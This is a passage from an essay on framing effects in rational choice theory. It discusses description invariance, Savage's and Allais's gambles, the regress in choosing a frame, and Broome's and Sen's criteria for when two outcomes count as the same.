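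But different definitions of a unique form give different forms. Allais's version of the gambles lists each prize with its total probability, while Savage's table lists the prize on each ticket. A person who always translated gambles into the same one of these formats would satisfy invariance, but they might take Gamble 4 if they used one format and Gamble 3 if they used the other. Invariance requires people to settle on a format but gives no reason to prefer one. Dominance can rule out formats that hide a better option, but it doesn't help here because neither Gamble 3 nor Gamble 4 dominates the other.

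Another candidate is the finest description, which distinguishes everything that could matter. Savage's grand world played this role. The finest description is appealing because a coarse one can leave out something important, as it did with Jones's car. But it is impossible to write down, and it may have no natural stopping point. Savage points out that even a cash prize is like a lottery ticket, since nobody knows what will happen to them once they have the money.

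The economist Michael Bacharach raised a different objection, which Grüne-Yanoff discusses, that some frames cannot be combined. A person can divide marks into triangles and non-triangles and also into blue and non-blue, which gives four combined classes. But a person can see certain marks either as Greek letters or as geometric shapes, not as both at once. Bacharach thought the same was true of asking "what should I do?" and "what should we do?" The marks example is not decisive, because a written list can record that a mark is both a triangle and a delta even if nobody can see it both ways at once. The "I" and "we" questions are harder to combine, because their answers can differ, and listing both answers does not settle which to act on.

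More detail can also distort a judgement. If the insurance seller replaces "illness" with 100 named diseases, each with a weight of 0.05, the believed chance of a hospital stay in Ahn and Ergin's model rises to 5.6/14.6, or 38%. Dividing "no hospital" into many parts could lower it again. For a person like this, the answer from the finest list depends on how the weights add up, and it need not be more accurate than the answer from a short list.

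Coarse frames can help people coordinate. Two people who have to pick the same number between 0 and 100 without communicating may both choose 50 because it stands out. A description that recorded every property of every number would make each number special in some way, so 50 might no longer stand out. Bacharach argued that people often coordinate because they share a partial frame.

A person could avoid choosing a frame by trusting only the preferences they hold under every frame. Salant and Rubinstein study a relation in which x ranks above y if the person chooses x over y under every frame. They identify conditions under which this relation is transitive, but have reservations about treating it as a measure of what is good for the person. Like incomplete preferences, it leaves some options unranked, including the two programmes in the disease problem for anyone whose choice between them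 changes with the frame.

Agreement across frames is a sensible test of a preference, and Kahneman and Tversky recommended something similar, but as a general rule it leaves too many options unranked. If someone picks the better marble lottery when the colours are separate and the worse one after they are merged, the rule ranks neither lottery above the other, even though one dominates. Its results also depend on which frames count. In another of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a consumer multiplies each product's value by its number of advertisements and buys the product with the highest total. A product worth 10 with one advertisement loses to a product worth 1 with eleven. If every possible advertising campaign counts as a frame, the rule never ranks any product above another. Excluding the absurd campaigns would help, but that requires a way to choose among frames.

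### Choosing how to choose

A person could perhaps treat the choice of frame as a decision. Savage would then compare two acts, "use the ticket table" and "use the list of probabilities". To apply expected utility theory, he would need to list the relevant states and each act's outcomes. That list is another frame, and if he treated the choice of that frame as a decision too, he would need yet another list, and so on.

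The regress would be harmless if people chose the same frame for the next decision whichever frame they started from. In the disease problem, each frame may instead lead people to choose it again. Someone who starts from the gain frame and asks which description better protects the 200 people who can be saved for certain will favour the gain wording. The loss wording will appeal to someone who starts from the loss frame and asks which description better reveals the chance of avoiding every death.

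Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1981 that the effort of exploring alternative frames can sometimes justify acting on the most readily available one. This is reasonable for small decisions, but it doesn't remove the regress, because a person deciding whether to stop needs some idea of what further thought might uncover. The average payments of the two marble lotteries differ by 20 cents, which hardly justifies ten minutes of thought. But people who see only the merged table don't know the difference is so small until they calculate it.

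People do stop reconsidering their frame. Savage stopped at a table he approved of, and Dietrich and colleagues find nothing in his account to suggest that he reasoned his way to that approval. A theory of rational choice can accept that judgement has to begin somewhere, but then it cannot claim that its axioms alone determine what a rational person chooses, since two people with the same tastes and beliefs might begin with different frames and never find a reason to change.

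### When two outcomes count as the same

A frame also determines which outcomes to treat as different, and a person can escape almost any charge of inconsistency by drawing finer distinctions. Take Savage's original choices. Suppose that winning nothing after turning down a sure $500,000 is a worse outcome than simply winning nothing, because of the regret. Give these outcomes utilities of −20 and 0, and give $500,000 a utility of 10 and $2,500,000 a utility of 12:

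- Gamble 1 is worth 10, and Gamble 2 is worth 0.1 · 12 + 0.89 · 10 + 0.01 · (−20) = 9.9
- Gamble 3 is worth 0.11 · 10 = 1.1, and Gamble 4 is worth 0.1 · 12 = 1.2

Gambles 1 and 4 are now the best choices under expected utility theory. The regret may well be real, but the same method could treat "200 people saved" and "400 people dead" as different outcomes because people feel differently when they read the two phrases. No two descriptions would then be equivalent, so nobody could violate description invariance.

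Savage saw that the theory could become a tautology if any choice could be reinterpreted to fit it. A pilot who performs a deadly stunt for no apparent reason seems to contradict the theory, but perhaps he needs to prove his courage to his colleagues or to himself. Savage found the first explanation acceptable and the second less convincing, and he thought that no firm rule could separate reasonable reinterpretations from the rest. Rubinstein and Salant note that people's perceptions of an object can differ in the same way. For example, one person may see a red triangle as a triangle, while another sees it as a red object.

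The philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as the same if it would be irrational to prefer one to the other. Under this rule, regret can justify a distinction between outcomes if it is rational to care about regret, but a change of wording alone cannot. Grüne-Yanoff objects that this makes invariance useless as a test of rationality, because one must know which preferences are rational before applying it. The economist Amartya Sen suggested grouping options that are alike in all relevant information, but it is difficult to give clear criteria for relevance.

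The circularity is a problem for anyone who hopes to derive all of rationality from consistency, but it matters less to someone willing to defend a view about what is worth caring about. An official choosing between programmes for 600 people can reasonably hold that the outcome consists of who lives and who dies, and that the official's own discomfort at the word "die" should not count. Given that view, invariance rules out choosing the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other if the official thinks one programme is better. A patient deciding about their own treatment, however, might reasonably count the dread that some descriptions cause, because the patient has to live with it.
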